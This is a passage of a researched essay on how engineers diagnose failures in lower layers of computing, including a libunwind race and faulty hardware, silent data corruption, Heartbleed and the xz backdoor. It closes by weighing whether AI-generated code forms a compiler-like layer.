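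They then spent a few days reconstructing the events before a single crash. In one core dump, all the functions involved were very small, and the stack pointer had gone wrong in the middle of a simple one. No plausible mistake in Rockset's code could cause that, so the engineers suspected the kernel. They read its source code, Azure's changes to it and other people's bug reports, and ran stress tests, but found nothing related.

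### A year of core dumps

Bronson compares this work to a doctor running test after test on one patient. The engineers decided to act more like epidemiologists and look for patterns across all the crashes. They had ChatGPT write a script that downloaded the first part of each core dump, extracted the processor's registers and used the logs to discard known false matches. The script then labelled each crash as a return to zero, a misplaced stack pointer or something else. They ran it on every core dump Rockset had produced in live use over the previous year.

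The two labels turned out to describe separate groups of crashes:

| | Return to zero | Misplaced stack pointer |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Many clusters and regions | One region |
| When | More often recently, with no clear start | From a clear start date |
| Which virtual machines | No clear pattern | None that had been running for a long time |
| Cause | A race in GNU libunwind | One faulty physical machine |

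The misplaced stack pointers had affected several virtual machines, but the pattern suggested that one bad physical computer was crashing whichever virtual machine ran on it. With a clean list of machines and times, the engineers traced the crashes to a single Azure host. They stopped using it, and crashes of this kind ended.

Several weeks of stress tests on that host never reproduced the error. The engineers correctly predicted that removing the host would stop the crashes, but they never learned what was wrong with its processor. They changed Rockset to log the registers whenever it crashed, so that they could recognise another such fault without a core dump. They also began to keep virtual machines for longer, since a bad host is easier to spot if the same virtual machine keeps crashing.

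Separating the groups also overturned an earlier conclusion. The engineers had ruled out C++ exceptions, which let a program stop what it is doing and jump to error-handling code, because some of the crashes were in code that never used them. Those crashes had all come from the bad host. The remaining crashes had all happened while the program was handling an exception.

Both faults occurred mostly inside `updateDocument` by coincidence. Rockset was always running that function when it threw the exceptions that mattered. The bad host was a type of machine that OpenAI used for bulk data loading, and those machines spent most of their time in the same function.

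### The race in GNU libunwind

The code that handles an exception may be many function calls back, so a library has to unwind the stack to reach it. Rockset was linked to two libraries that could do this. The engineers had expected it to use GCC's, but when they inspected the running program, they found it was calling GNU libunwind, a widely used open-source library.

GNU libunwind writes down, on the stack, the values that the registers should have when the program resumes. A short assembly routine then loads them. These are the two instructions that matter, with the field names shortened:

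```
mov RSP(%rdi), %rsp    # move the stack pointer to its new place
mov RIP(%rdi), %rcx    # read the address to resume from
```

The register `%rdi` holds the address of the saved values. On these processors the stack grows downwards in memory, and the kernel may overwrite anything more than 128 bytes below the stack pointer. The first instruction moves the stack pointer up past the saved values, so the kernel could overwrite them before the second instruction reads one of them.

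This is harmless unless a signal arrives between the two instructions. When a signal arrives, the kernel interrupts a thread, stores some data in the free part of the stack, and runs a separate piece of code called the signal handler. If that data or the handler's own data overwrites the saved address, the program resumes in the wrong place. In Rockset's crashes, the address had become zero. Like the Go bug that Cloudflare found, this bug caused crashes only when an interruption came at one exact point.

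The routine finishes by putting the address on the stack and returning to it, as a function would, so the core dumps seemed to show an ordinary function with a damaged return address.

The engineers first thought that such a race was too rare to explain more than a dozen crashes a day, so they estimated its probability. A modern processor can run several simple instructions per cycle, which makes the dangerous window about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds long. To measure how much time each query used, Rockset arranged for a signal roughly every 10⁻² seconds of processor time. The chance that a signal fell in the window was therefore about 10⁻¹⁰ ÷ 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ for each exception.

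An overloaded Rockset machine could throw about 10⁴ exceptions per second, because the program used them to slow down incoming data. At 10⁻⁸ crashes per exception, that gives 10⁻⁴ crashes per second, or one every 10⁴ seconds (a little under three hours). Two machines that stayed overloaded all day would crash about 17 times in total. This rough estimate assumes that every signal in the window does damage, but it shows that the race was common enough to explain the crashes.

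The same arithmetic mostly explains why the bug went unnoticed for 18 years. A program that threw one exception per second and received one signal per second would crash about once every 300 years. A crash also requires the signal handler to use enough of the stack to reach the saved values. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had added a function call to Rockset's handler that made it use more of the stack. Bronson's team found no crashes of this kind from before that change, and only a few until the load on Rockset increased.

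The engineers switched Rockset to GCC's library. They also sent GNU libunwind's developers a fix and a reproducer, and checked that other unwinding libraries did not have a similar bug.

### How much knowledge the data replaced

Bronson concludes that the most important step was building a good data set, not "the clever assembly reading or deep knowledge of the details". This seems right for the bad host, because once the engineers had the dates and places of the crashes, someone who knew little about processors could probably have picked out the machine.

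Building the data set still required some knowledge. Somebody had to decide to label a zero address and a misplaced stack pointer separately, and to know that the registers in a core dump would distinguish them. The engineers had learned what to look for by studying a few crashes closely, even though this had not led them to the cause.

Diagnosing the libunwind bug required much more knowledge. The data let the engineers rule out the misleading cases, but they still had to know how C++ unwinds the stack and which memory the kernel may overwrite, and then find the fault in assembly code. Without that knowledge, they might have tried the other library and seen the crashes stop. That would have solved OpenAI's problem, but nobody would have known that the bug also existed in other people's programs.

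### From missing files to core 59

Five years earlier, engineers at Facebook, now Meta, had found a faulty processor by the doctor's method. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that stored compressed files and decompressed them on request. It ran on Spark, which divides a large job among many machines. Some files went missing from the output, and programs that needed them failed.

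Before decompressing a file, the system calculated its size and skipped the file if the size was zero. One machine occasionally calculated zero for files that were not empty. Its logs showed nothing wrong, so several engineering teams had to add logging at every step of the job to find the machine.

They then reduced the job to a program that ran on this machine alone. It still failed only now and then until they restricted it to a single thread. After that, the same calculations failed every time on the processor's core 59. The core correctly calculated 1.1⁵², rounded down, as 142, but for 1.1⁵³ it gave 0 instead of 156. Some of its other mistakes would have been harder to notice, such as 32,809 for 1.1¹⁰⁷ instead of 26,854.

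To find the faulty instruction, the engineers needed to see the machine code. The program was written in Scala, which runs on Java's runtime, and the runtime generates machine code while the program runs. They used a diagnostic option to print that code and got 430,000 lines. They traced what the calculation needed and removed the rest, which left a 60-line program that reproduced the error. They then used it to find more bad processors elsewhere in the company.

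Dixit and colleagues give advice for such work, including how to handle the stack and references to fixed memory addresses. The work also requires knowledge of processor architecture and skill with debuggers, which they leave out, saying that other publications cover them. An engineer would need to know both already to follow the advice.

### Processors that fail without stopping

When a processor gives a wrong result and nothing reports an error, engineers call it silent data corruption. Google had also encountered this problem. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) call the cores responsible "mercurial". Most system software is designed on the assumption that a broken processor will stop, but these cores kept running and had passed the manufacturer's tests. The defect sometimes seemed to affect only one component of the processor, so a small change to a program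 could make the same core much more or less reliable.

Dixit and colleagues found hundreds of bad processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. Meta (2025) gives a more precise rate of about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for errors caused by radiation. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) also estimates that about 1,000 chips per million at Google silently corrupt data. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, with no clear improvement in newer ones. About 5,000 chips per million had a manufacturing defect that factory tests had missed, while the industry expects 500 at most.

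A company with 100,000 processors would therefore have about 100 that sometimes corrupt data. The median bad processor in Google's tests gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 51 days, so several weeks of stress tests could easily miss such a fault. OpenAI's bad host had crashed several virtual machines, so it probably failed more often in normal use, and the tests may not have recreated the conditions that triggered the failures.

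Those conditions are hard to recreate. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 3,000 Google servers that other methods had already flagged as suspect or defective. The researchers' tool modifies ordinary programs to run many of their instructions twice and compare the answers. This catches an error only when the two answers differ, and the researchers found that a defective processor usually doesn't make the same mistake every time. In 24% of the errors they examined on one group of servers, both answers were wrong but different from each other.

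In one set of test programs, the comparisons caught 89 defective servers, 39% more than the programs' own checks of their final results. Tests made from other programs raised the total to 100. Whether an instruction failed depended largely on the internal state in which earlier instructions had left the processor.

The researchers also ran individual failing instructions on their own for 100 hours per core, using the inputs that had failed before. Only one server failed again. Another failed when it ran a short block of code around the instruction, and the rest did not fail. Core 59 was unusually easy to diagnose by comparison, because it got the same sum wrong every time. For most faulty processors, probably no one could have produced a 60-line reproducer.

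### Finding bad hardware in a large fleet

Companies look for such processors mainly by running calculations whose answers they already know, or by examining crashes and other suspicious events for signs of a bad machine.

Meta tests its machines for data corruption in two ways. Fleetscanner tests machines while they are out of use for maintenance and covers every machine within 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers all the machines in days. According to Data Center Knowledge, Meta found in 2022 that short tests like Ripple's would catch 70% of the corruption within 15 days. The rest needed the longer tests, which then reached each machine about every six months.

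Meta's third tool, Hardware Sentinel, collects the errors that ordinary programs raise and looks for cores with too many of them, much as OpenAI's engineers looked for a pattern in their core dumps. It runs no tests, and Meta reports that it does 41% better than the methods based on testing.

Google's figures also show how useful this kind of evidence is. On one widely used type of server, tests before the machines entered service found 12% of the defective ones, and later routine tests found another 29%. Investigating suspicious events found 49%, and checks built into important programs found the last 10%. Each method could find only what the earlier ones had missed, so the figures don't show which method works best, but they do show that routine tests missed 59% of the defective machines.

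Another approach is to check a program's calculations while it runs. *Orthrus* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses spare processor cores for this. With one spare core, it caught 87% of the errors the researchers deliberately introduced, and with four it caught 96%. Vavelidou and colleagues note that nobody has shown the usual models of hardware faults to be accurate, so real defects may be harder to catch.

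Faulty memory in people's own computers causes similar trouble. The Firefox developer gabrielesvelto began investigating it when colleagues working on the browser's garbage collector met crashes that seemed impossible. A garbage collector reads through large amounts of memory full of pointers, so it is especially likely to hit a bad bit. In one week, about 25,000 of 470,000 crash reports showed signs that a single bit had changed. The developer thinks the true share could be up to 10%, because the detection method is cautious. A memory test that runs for at most three seconds after a crash found one real fault for every two flagged crashes. Computers with faulty memory crash more often than others, so the share of computers with faults is presumably lower than the share of crashes they cause.

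In the same discussion, someone who works on a popular phone app said their team follows the rule "one crash is zero crashes" and ignores a new crash until it happens again. This saves them a lot of time investigating random hardware errors. But any team following the rule would also have missed the libunwind bug if their program hit it only once.

Training a large AI model can make a bad chip much harder to find, because thousands of chips exchange results at every step. Meta describes errors that produce an invalid number, which spreads until the whole cluster stops. Engineers then repeat a few training steps on smaller and smaller groups of machines, much as Martin halved a list of kernel files. This works only if the error happens again. If the wrong numbers look plausible, training appears to continue normally, and it can take weeks or months for anyone to notice that the model isn't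 improving.

Even when a company finds a bad processor, it seldom learns what was wrong. Mitra and colleagues report that it can take experts several months to prove that a chip is defective, so Google usually has the chip replaced. It returns fewer than 10% of the defective chips to their manufacturers for study, choosing those that look most informative. The manufacturers know the design, but for technical and legal reasons they often can't run the programs that failed. They could not reproduce any fault in 36% of the chips they received, and another 7% had been damaged in shipping.

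## Who held lower-level knowledge, how many they were and how they learned it

The person who explains a failure is often neither the one who noticed it nor the one who can repair it. The table compares twelve cases, from the first Fortran compiler to Microsoft's outage in November 2026.

| Failure | Who noticed | Who explained | Who repaired | Main tool | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Fortran compiler, 1957 | Customers | The compiler's authors | The compiler's authors | Customers' reports | About five months for the whole batch |
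| Linux tun driver, 2009 | Kapun | Kozlowski (the crash), Spengler (the danger) | Kozlowski and Miller | Source code | Two days to patch; the danger emerged in mid-July |
| Wrong code from C compilers, 2011 | Yang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues, compiler developers | Compiler developers | Differential testing | Three years for 325 bugs |
| Crashing monitor program, 2017 | Martin | Martin | Go's developers | Comparing kernel builds | About four weeks |
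| Races in online shops, 2017 | Shop users, for four of the faults | Warszawski and Bailis | Not stated | SQL logs | Not stated |
| Discord's two-minute spikes, 2020 | Discord | Discord | Discord, by moving to Rust | Go's source code | Not stated |
| Missing files at Facebook, 2021 | Facebook | Facebook | Not stated | 60-line reproducer | Not stated |
| Split addition in Go, 2025 | Cloudflare | Cloudflare | Go's developers | Core dump | Weeks of work, with a month's gap |
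| AWS outage, 2025 | AWS and its customers | AWS | AWS | Not stated | 50 minutes to find the faulty records, 14½ hours in all |
| Python's memory growth, 2026 | Johnson and other users | Peters and Shannon | Python's developers, by restoring the old collector | Memory profiler, test program | Seven months from release |
| Race in GNU libunwind, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also sent the developers a fix | A year of core dumps | Not stated |
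| Microsoft 365 outage, 2026 | Microsoft and its customers | Microsoft | Microsoft | Not stated | About 15 hours until the repair began |

Outsiders twice explained a fault in Go, but both times they needed Go's developers to change the code for everyone. In the two cloud outages, only the provider explained the failure, because nobody else had the logs.

The times are only a rough guide to difficulty. AWS and Microsoft finished in hours because millions of people were waiting, while Cloudflare could leave its crashing program alone for a month.

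### The people who did the explaining

Maintainers who wrote a layer's code have an advantage in diagnosing its failures. In 1957 Hal Stern could pass each Fortran error to the person who wrote the relevant section. Maintainers' knowledge goes out of date when someone else rewrites the layer, as Tim Peters found with Python's new garbage collector.

Companies that run software at very large scale see rare faults often. By Bronson's arithmetic, the race condition in GNU libunwind might crash a lightly loaded program once in 300 years. A company running 100,000 copies of that program would see about 330 crashes a year. Cloudflare, Google, Meta and OpenAI all run software at this scale, and they can pay people to investigate. A small company with the same bug might see one odd crash, restart the program and never see another.

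Academic tool-builders can cause failures instead of waiting for them. Yang and colleagues made compilers fail by feeding them random programs, and Warszawski and Bailis attacked their own copies of online shops. These researchers knew the lower layer because they studied it for a living. But the people who maintained the code usually didn't know them, and some ignored them.

Security researchers study lower layers because attackers can exploit anything the machine does, whether or not the interface specifies it. Spengler saw that the tun bug, which kernel developers had seen as an ordinary crash, could be used to take over the machine.

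The remaining people who explained failures were application engineers who learned the lower layer during the incident, such as those at Discord and Cloudflare. They offer the best support for the claim that somebody can always diagnose a failure in a lower layer, because any company with a problem could have engineers like them. But they already knew a good deal. Cloudflare's engineers could use a debugger and read machine instructions, and Martin had kept services running at Google. The published accounts rarely describe what people knew beforehand, so it is hard to say how much someone needs to know, beyond realising that a core dump is worth opening, before they can learn the rest under pressure.

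### Did most programmers stop learning the lower layers?

There is little direct evidence that most programmers stopped learning what lies beneath their tools, though it seems obvious that they did. A good test would be to examine programmers on machine code every decade, but nobody appears to have done this. The recommended university curricula are a reasonable substitute.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has published curriculum recommendations since 1968, later with the IEEE Computer Society, an engineers' association. The recommendations list core hours, meaning classroom time on topics that graduates are expected to know. For computer architecture, the study of how processors and memory work, the *CS2013 final report* lists 36 core hours in the 2001 edition and 16 in the 2013 edition. ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) lists 9 for the 2023 edition. A typical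 course has about 40 hours, so the core hours for architecture fell from nearly a full course to less than a quarter of one.

Part of this drop is a matter of relabelling. The 2013 edition added an area called Systems Fundamentals, which teaches how the layers from hardware to applications interact, and another on parallel computing. Both took over material that had belonged to older areas. Adding up all the areas concerned with lower layers gives a different picture:

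| Core hours | 2001 | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 36 | 16 | 9 |
| Operating systems | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Networking | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Parallel and distributed computing | – | 15 | 9 |
| Systems fundamentals | – | 27 | 18 |
| Total for these areas | 69 | 83 | 51 |
| All core hours | 280 | 308 | 270 |

By this count, lower layers rose from 25% of core time in 2001 to 27% in 2013, then fell to 19%. The comparison is imperfect because the 2001 networking hours also covered web development and security, and because universities in 2013 could skip up to a fifth of the less essential topics, which would reduce the 83 hours to about 72. Even so, the decline seems to have come after 2013. Mathematics gained the most time over the same period, from 41 hours to 55.

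The 2023 edition also lets universities choose some areas to teach in depth. A student whose university chose architecture could get 16 more hours of it, for a total of 25. Under these guidelines, a minority of graduates would therefore know the hardware well, and the rest would know a little about it.

Teaching time for assembly language fell more clearly. *AR. Architecture (33 core hours)*, a draft of the 2001 curriculum, gave 9 hours to how a computer works at the level of assembly language. The 2013 edition, reproduced in ACM's *AR*, gave it 6 and expected students to write simple assembly programs. Kumar, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Computer Science Curricula 2023*, give it 1 hour, enough to outline how a processor fetches and carries out instructions. They moved assembly programming to the in-depth topics, along with interrupts and how a function call returns to its caller.

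Cloudflare's and OpenAI's engineers needed to know these topics to explain their crashes. Students may still encounter some of them in courses on operating systems or programming languages. The aim also remains in the guidelines. The 2013 edition warned professionals against treating the computer as a black box "that executes programs by magic", and Kumar and colleagues still urge programmers to look inside the box.

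Database teaching now focuses on using databases. According to Kumar and colleagues, today's graduates are expected to have the skills of a database user "rather than implementor", mainly designing tables and writing queries. Those skills should be enough to recognise that a program is running 201 queries where one would do, but they might not be enough to explain why two transactions can both pass a uniqueness check.

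The first programming language a student learns probably matters too. The *CS2013 final report* noted that introductory courses were moving from C to garbage-collected languages such as Java and Python. It said these languages help beginners but may obscure how the machine runs a program.

All of these figures describe recommendations. Universities may teach more or less, and many programmers never took a computing degree.

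Stack Overflow (2025) asked developers which languages they wanted to work in over the next year. Of the 31,771 who answered, 6.9% chose assembly, 39.3% Python and 14.5% C. Among those who had done extensive work in assembly during the past year, 45.3% wanted to continue. Separate charts for professionals and people learning to code paired the languages each group used with those they wanted to use next, leaving out any pairing that fewer than about a tenth of the group reported. Assembly appeared on the learners' chart but not on the professionals'. Students probably meet assembly in a course and then seldom need it at work.

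People choose whether to answer this survey, and wanting to use a language isn't the same as knowing it. Someone may read assembly in a debugger a few times a year without counting that as working in it. Still, the survey and the curricula both indicate that only a small share of programmers now deal with machine instructions, whereas in 1954 nearly all did.

### A smaller share of many more people

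The number of people who can read machine code has very likely gone up, even if their share of programmers has fallen, because the profession has grown so much. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 10,000 people wrote programs in the mid-1950s and all of them knew machine code. If 20 million people write programs today and only 1% know it, the share has fallen by a factor of 100, but the number has risen to 200,000. The 6.9% in Stack Overflow's survey alone comes to about 2,200 people.

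On these grounds, a general shortage of people who understand computers at a low level seems unlikely. But having enough of them overall doesn't mean that enough people understand any particular system. Being able to read Intel machine code is of limited use in working out why AWS's DNS automation deleted a plan that was still in use. There is also more code to understand. A handful of people wrote the first Fortran compiler, while Clang has two million lines, more than anyone could know in detail.

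A company with a broken system needs people who know the layer that failed, have access to it and are free to help. Some widely used software has had only one such person.

### OpenSSL, 2014

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts internet traffic. It lets programmers set up a secure connection without understanding cryptography, and by 2014 a large part of the web relied on it.

OpenSSL's heartbeat feature lets a computer check that a connection is still alive. The computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other computer sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, state a length of about 64,000 bytes, and receive that byte followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The bug, called Heartbleed, had been in released versions for two years when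 Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it independently.

Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's money, wrote in a blog post that April that donations usually came to about $2,000 a year. One developer, Stephen Henson, worked on the project full time, and the rest had other jobs. Marquess thought the project needed at least six full-time people and was surprised only that such bugs hadn't turned up more often.

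Thousands of people knew C and cryptography well enough to spot the missing check that caused Heartbleed. The code was public, and the mistake is easy to see once someone points it out, but hardly any of them had a reason to read it. Large technology companies set up a fund only after the failure. It paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, a fairly cheap remedy for the shortage of people reading the code.

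### COBOL, 2020

In April 2020, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that the state's unemployment system still used. The pandemic had put millions of Americans out of work, claims had risen to many times their usual level, and people could not file them. According to news reports, the country had let its supply of COBOL programmers die out.

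The historian Mar Hicks disputed this account a few months later in *Built to Last*, an essay in the magazine Logic. According to Hicks, New Jersey's failure was in the website where people filed their claims, which was written in Java, a much newer language, and not in the COBOL programs that processed the claims. Hicks also argued that governments had saved money for years by dismissing the people who maintained these systems, and that plenty of COBOL programmers were willing to help.

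If Hicks is right, New Jersey's officials looked for the fault in the wrong layer. They appealed for people who knew COBOL, the old layer, but someone who could tell which layer had failed would have been more useful. Even volunteers who knew COBOL would have had to learn how the state's own programs calculated benefits, which the people who had maintained those programs already knew.

### The xz backdoor, 2024

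In March 2024 Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer at Microsoft, was measuring the speed of small changes to the database and needed an otherwise idle computer. Freund noticed that SSH, the program for logging in to a machine remotely, was using a surprising amount of processor time. Automated attackers were trying to log in with made-up user names, which SSH should have rejected almost at once. A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8.

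Freund ran a profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time. It showed time being spent in liblzma, a compression library that SSH had little reason to use heavily, but not which function was responsible. Freund also remembered a strange warning from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier, after some software updates. Following these clues, Freund found a backdoor that would let whoever held a secret key run commands on the machine.

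The backdoor was in xz, the project that produces liblzma. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to xz for more than two years and become a maintainer. The attacker hid the harmful code in files that looked like test data. The instructions for unpacking it were only in the released packages, so a person who read just the public source repository would have missed them.

Until Jia Tan arrived, xz depended on one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, who had written publicly about having little energy for the project. The attacker used this shortage of maintainers to gain access. Other accounts, probably also controlled by the attacker, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help.

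Freund posted the findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first affected release and before most stable versions of Linux had adopted it. Freund wasn't a security researcher and said so in the announcement. Years of work on database performance had taught Freund what a normal delay looked like and how to use a profiler. Many people have these skills, but few would have investigated a half-second delay on a test machine. Freund later said the discovery had required many coincidences. Without them, somebody else might have found the backdoor a month later, or only after attackers had used it widely.

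### Failures that nobody explained

People write about the bugs they solve. An engineer who gives up after three weeks has no solution to write about, and a company has little reason to disclose that it doesn't know why its service failed. Published diagnoses therefore make diagnosis look more reliable than it is.

The distortion could be large. Suppose engineers investigate 100 difficult failures and solve 50 of them. If they publish one in five of the solved cases and one in 50 of the unsolved ones, readers will see 10 solved cases and one unsolved case. The success rate will appear to be 91% instead of 50%. The real publication rates are unknown, but it would be surprising if people published unsolved cases as readily as solved ones.

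Collections that include outages whether or not anyone explained them are less prone to this problem. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) covers 597 unplanned outages at 32 popular internet services between 2009 and 2015, using 1,247 news stories and public incident reports. These sources stated no cause for many of the outages.

That doesn't mean nobody found one. The provider may have known the cause and kept it private, or announced it somewhere the researchers didn't look. Outsiders can't tell these cases from failures that nobody could explain. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) points out that American public agencies evaluate the reliability of cars. Cloud services have no such standard evaluation, which makes it hard for users to learn from serious failures.

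A maintainer of the programming language Pony has written a rare account of giving up on a bug. Pony handles errors by unwinding the stack, which kept causing crashes on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer with an Arm processor. The maintainer searched for the cause on and off for several years.

The conditions for diagnosis were better than in most of the successful cases. A few lines of code reliably triggered the crash. The maintainer compared the unwinding code with its specification line by line, several times, and a colleague checked it too. Both thought it was correct. The intermediate code that Pony's compiler passed to LLVM was the same for Arm as for Intel-type processors, where nothing crashed. The crash disappeared when the maintainer turned on optimisation or linked the program differently.

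All this made LLVM's Arm code generator the main suspect. The maintainer never had the weeks needed to prove it by working inside LLVM, and instead rewrote Pony's error handling to avoid unwinding. In the new version, each function that can fail returns a flag showing whether it failed, and the caller checks it. A rough test of the ordinary case, where nothing fails, ran about 5% faster. The maintainer writes that if the crashes stop, this will show only that the symptom has gone.

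Cloudflare's bug was very similar and also involved stack unwinding on Arm processors. The Pony maintainer may well have known more about compilers than Cloudflare's engineers did when they started. But Cloudflare could spend weeks of paid time on the problem and had a steady supply of crashes from its huge network, while Pony's users generated far fewer clues. The maintainer similarly suspected that bugs survive in LLVM's code for Linux on Arm because too few people run it.

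Even some of the successes, including OpenAI's and Cloudflare's, left questions open. A competent person with public source code and a reliable reproducer can still be unable to explain a failure.

### Knowledge that fades when practice stops

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi gave a reason in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) to doubt that a layer's maintainers could preserve what they know just by writing it down before they retire. Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but haven't put into words, and perhaps can't, such as how to ride a bicycle.

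MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers. The designers had detailed documents and powerful computer programs, but the programs only approximated what happens in an explosion, so the designers had to judge when to trust the results and whether a small design change would matter. They acquired this judgement over years, by working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with real tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if testing and design stopped for long enough, the last people with this judgement would retire and nuclear weapons would be partly uninvented, even though the documents would still exist.

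MacKenzie and Spinardi supported this with the history of early weapons programmes. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still needed about four years to build their own. Britain didn't have a bomb until 1952, even though some British scientists had worked on the original at Los Alamos. Neither case isolates the effect of tacit knowledge, because both countries also had to build factories and produce plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that a later generation could reinvent the bomb, probably more easily than the first time, because it would know that a bomb was possible.

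Their case is weapons design, and software differs in ways that make the loss of knowledge less likely. A programmer can test an idea about a compiler in seconds and at no cost, while treaties restrict weapons tests. Source code also describes a program much more fully than a blueprint describes a bomb. Sayre and Goldberg could finish debugging the Fortran compiler without Sheldon Best, largely by studying his code.

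Even so, some of the knowledge in these cases was tacit. PostgreSQL's manual calls reading query plans an art that takes experience. Freund knew that half a second was too long. The purpose of the kernel's protection against bugs like the one in tun had been recorded, but the developer who questioned it years later didn't know to look for it.

The nuclear comparison fits best where few people can practise. Anyone can take a compiler apart at home, but only AWS's staff can practise recovering its lease system. The test that AWS began building after the 2025 outage should let them practise without another outage.

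This affects how universities should use the hours they have left. *Now's the Time* (Sekharan and Thiruvathukal, 2026) argues that computing degrees should treat data structures and algorithms as building blocks for larger systems. Students would learn how a component behaves, what resources it uses and how it fails, without having to rebuild it each time. The essay still argues for keeping the fundamentals, because "you cannot specify, critique, or audit what you do not understand". This is probably a sensible use of limited time for most graduates. But the designers in MacKenzie and Spinardi's study would have doubted that students can understand a component well enough to diagnose it if they have never built or repaired one, and the essay offers no evidence on this.

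## Whether AI-written code is another layer of the same kind

In January 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted that English was the hottest new programming language. Haldar took this almost literally in *LLMs are compilers*. A compiler turns C into machine instructions, and a language model turns English into C or Python, so the code that programmers used to write becomes an output. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models and compilers, also counts generating code from a description among the translations between levels of abstraction that make something a compiler.

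The case for the analogy is mostly historical. Haldar recounts that assembly programmers in the 1950s objected that compilers were inefficient and took away control, and some feared for their status. Honeywell admitted in a 1965 briefing that a highly skilled assembly programmer could still beat a COBOL compiler, but questioned how many such people an average installation had or needed. In *Coding agents as the new compilers*, Dash (2026) remembers older colleagues who checked the assembly code their tools produced until they came to trust it. Dash expects the same with coding agents. People would write specifications and run tests, a named person would be accountable for the human testing, and nobody would inspect the code.

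Schmidt (2026), in *You Already Live in an Illusion. Get Over It*, compares AI-written code to garbage collection. In 2008 Schmidt managed developers who spent a lot of time tuning Java's collector, and when the company's website hung for 10 seconds under load, Schmidt wanted someone who knew the settings. Better collectors and faster hardware later made this expertise unnecessary for most companies. Schmidt calls this process absorption, in which a new layer handles the main failures of the old one and only a few specialists still need to understand them. On this view, today's faults in AI-written code will also fade, perhaps within five years.

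This history includes only the layers that succeeded. Feng, Damevski and Santos (2026), in *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver*, point out that model-driven engineering, program synthesis and low-code platforms also promised to free people from writing code line by line, and none did so for most programmers. Even garbage collection isn't fully absorbed, as Python's return to its old collector in 2026 showed. Schmidt concedes in a footnote that the lower layer still matters after absorption, though less often. Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, accepts that agents are not compilers yet, because in most cases people can't throw away the code and regenerate it with confidence.

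### Do the same words give the same program?

The usual objection is that models are not deterministic. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the software security company Trail of Bits, argues that a compiler may rearrange a program but has to preserve its meaning. A model given the same prompt twice will probably write different code. Asked to add error handling, it may catch exceptions one time and only log the errors the next. Alenezi's *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) similarly says that every earlier shift kept a deterministic relationship between what people wrote and what the machine executed.

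Haldar replies in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Garbage collectors run at unpredictable times, threads run in varying order, and caches don't always hold the data a program needs.

Most of these examples concern how a computer produces a result, not what the result is. PostgreSQL may choose a different query plan tomorrow, but it will return the same rows. Das (2025), who writes compilers for fun, notes that even compilers can vary, and that this is acceptable as long as they preserve the program's meaning. Determinism alone wouldn't help much, since a model with its randomness switched off could write the same wrong program every time.

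Haldar's reply works when bad results can be detected, as TCP detects missing data. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model writes a correct program 90% of the time and a developer keeps generating programs until one passes the tests. If the tests catch 95% of wrong programs, about 0.6% of accepted programs will be wrong (0.005 ÷ 0.905). If the tests catch only half, about 5% will be wrong (0.05 ÷ 0.95). Reliability depends heavily on the tests, and whoever writes them has to know what the program should do.

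In another Trail of Bits example, three leading models translated a C function that adds 1 to a whole number, and all three wrote the same Python, `return n + 1`. In C the number can overflow, while in Python it keeps getting bigger, so Trail of Bits counts this as a change of meaning. But overflow is undefined in C, so by the rule that C compilers follow, the translation is correct, because it gives the right answer in every case the language defines. It would be wrong only if the original programmer had relied on the number wrapping round, as the programmers whose overflow checks GCC deleted had done, and the models had no information about what the programmer intended.

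### What a prompt leaves open

Keles, a programmer who had long objected that models make things up, later considered a hypothetical model that never does. If someone asked it for a note-taking app, it would still have to choose how to store the notes, handle errors and protect the data. People have always written vague requirements, but a human programmer had to face these choices one by one, whereas a model can turn a vague request directly into a running program.

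This makes it hard to say what would count as a wrong translation. Csmith could expose compiler errors because each of its test programs had only one correct meaning. If two models write different apps from the same prompt, both apps may be correct. *Imprompt* (2026), which presents a programming language for prompts, has a small version of this problem. Its two compilers can behave differently on the same program, and the paper discusses in what sense they implement the same language.

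Edsger Dijkstra predicted such trouble in the 1970s. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he argued that formal symbols are a privilege rather than a burden, because a few simple rules exclude nonsense that is nearly impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He guessed that if people had been able to instruct computers only in their native languages, computer science would have consisted mainly of working out how to get from those languages to a formal system.

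Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, try to calculate when formal language becomes the cheaper choice. They measure information in bits and use four quantities:

- H is the information needed to identify the exact program a user has in mind.
- σ is how much of that information the task requires.
- R is the redundancy of the programming language.
- Δ is the extra cost of describing programs in a language that people also use for everything else.

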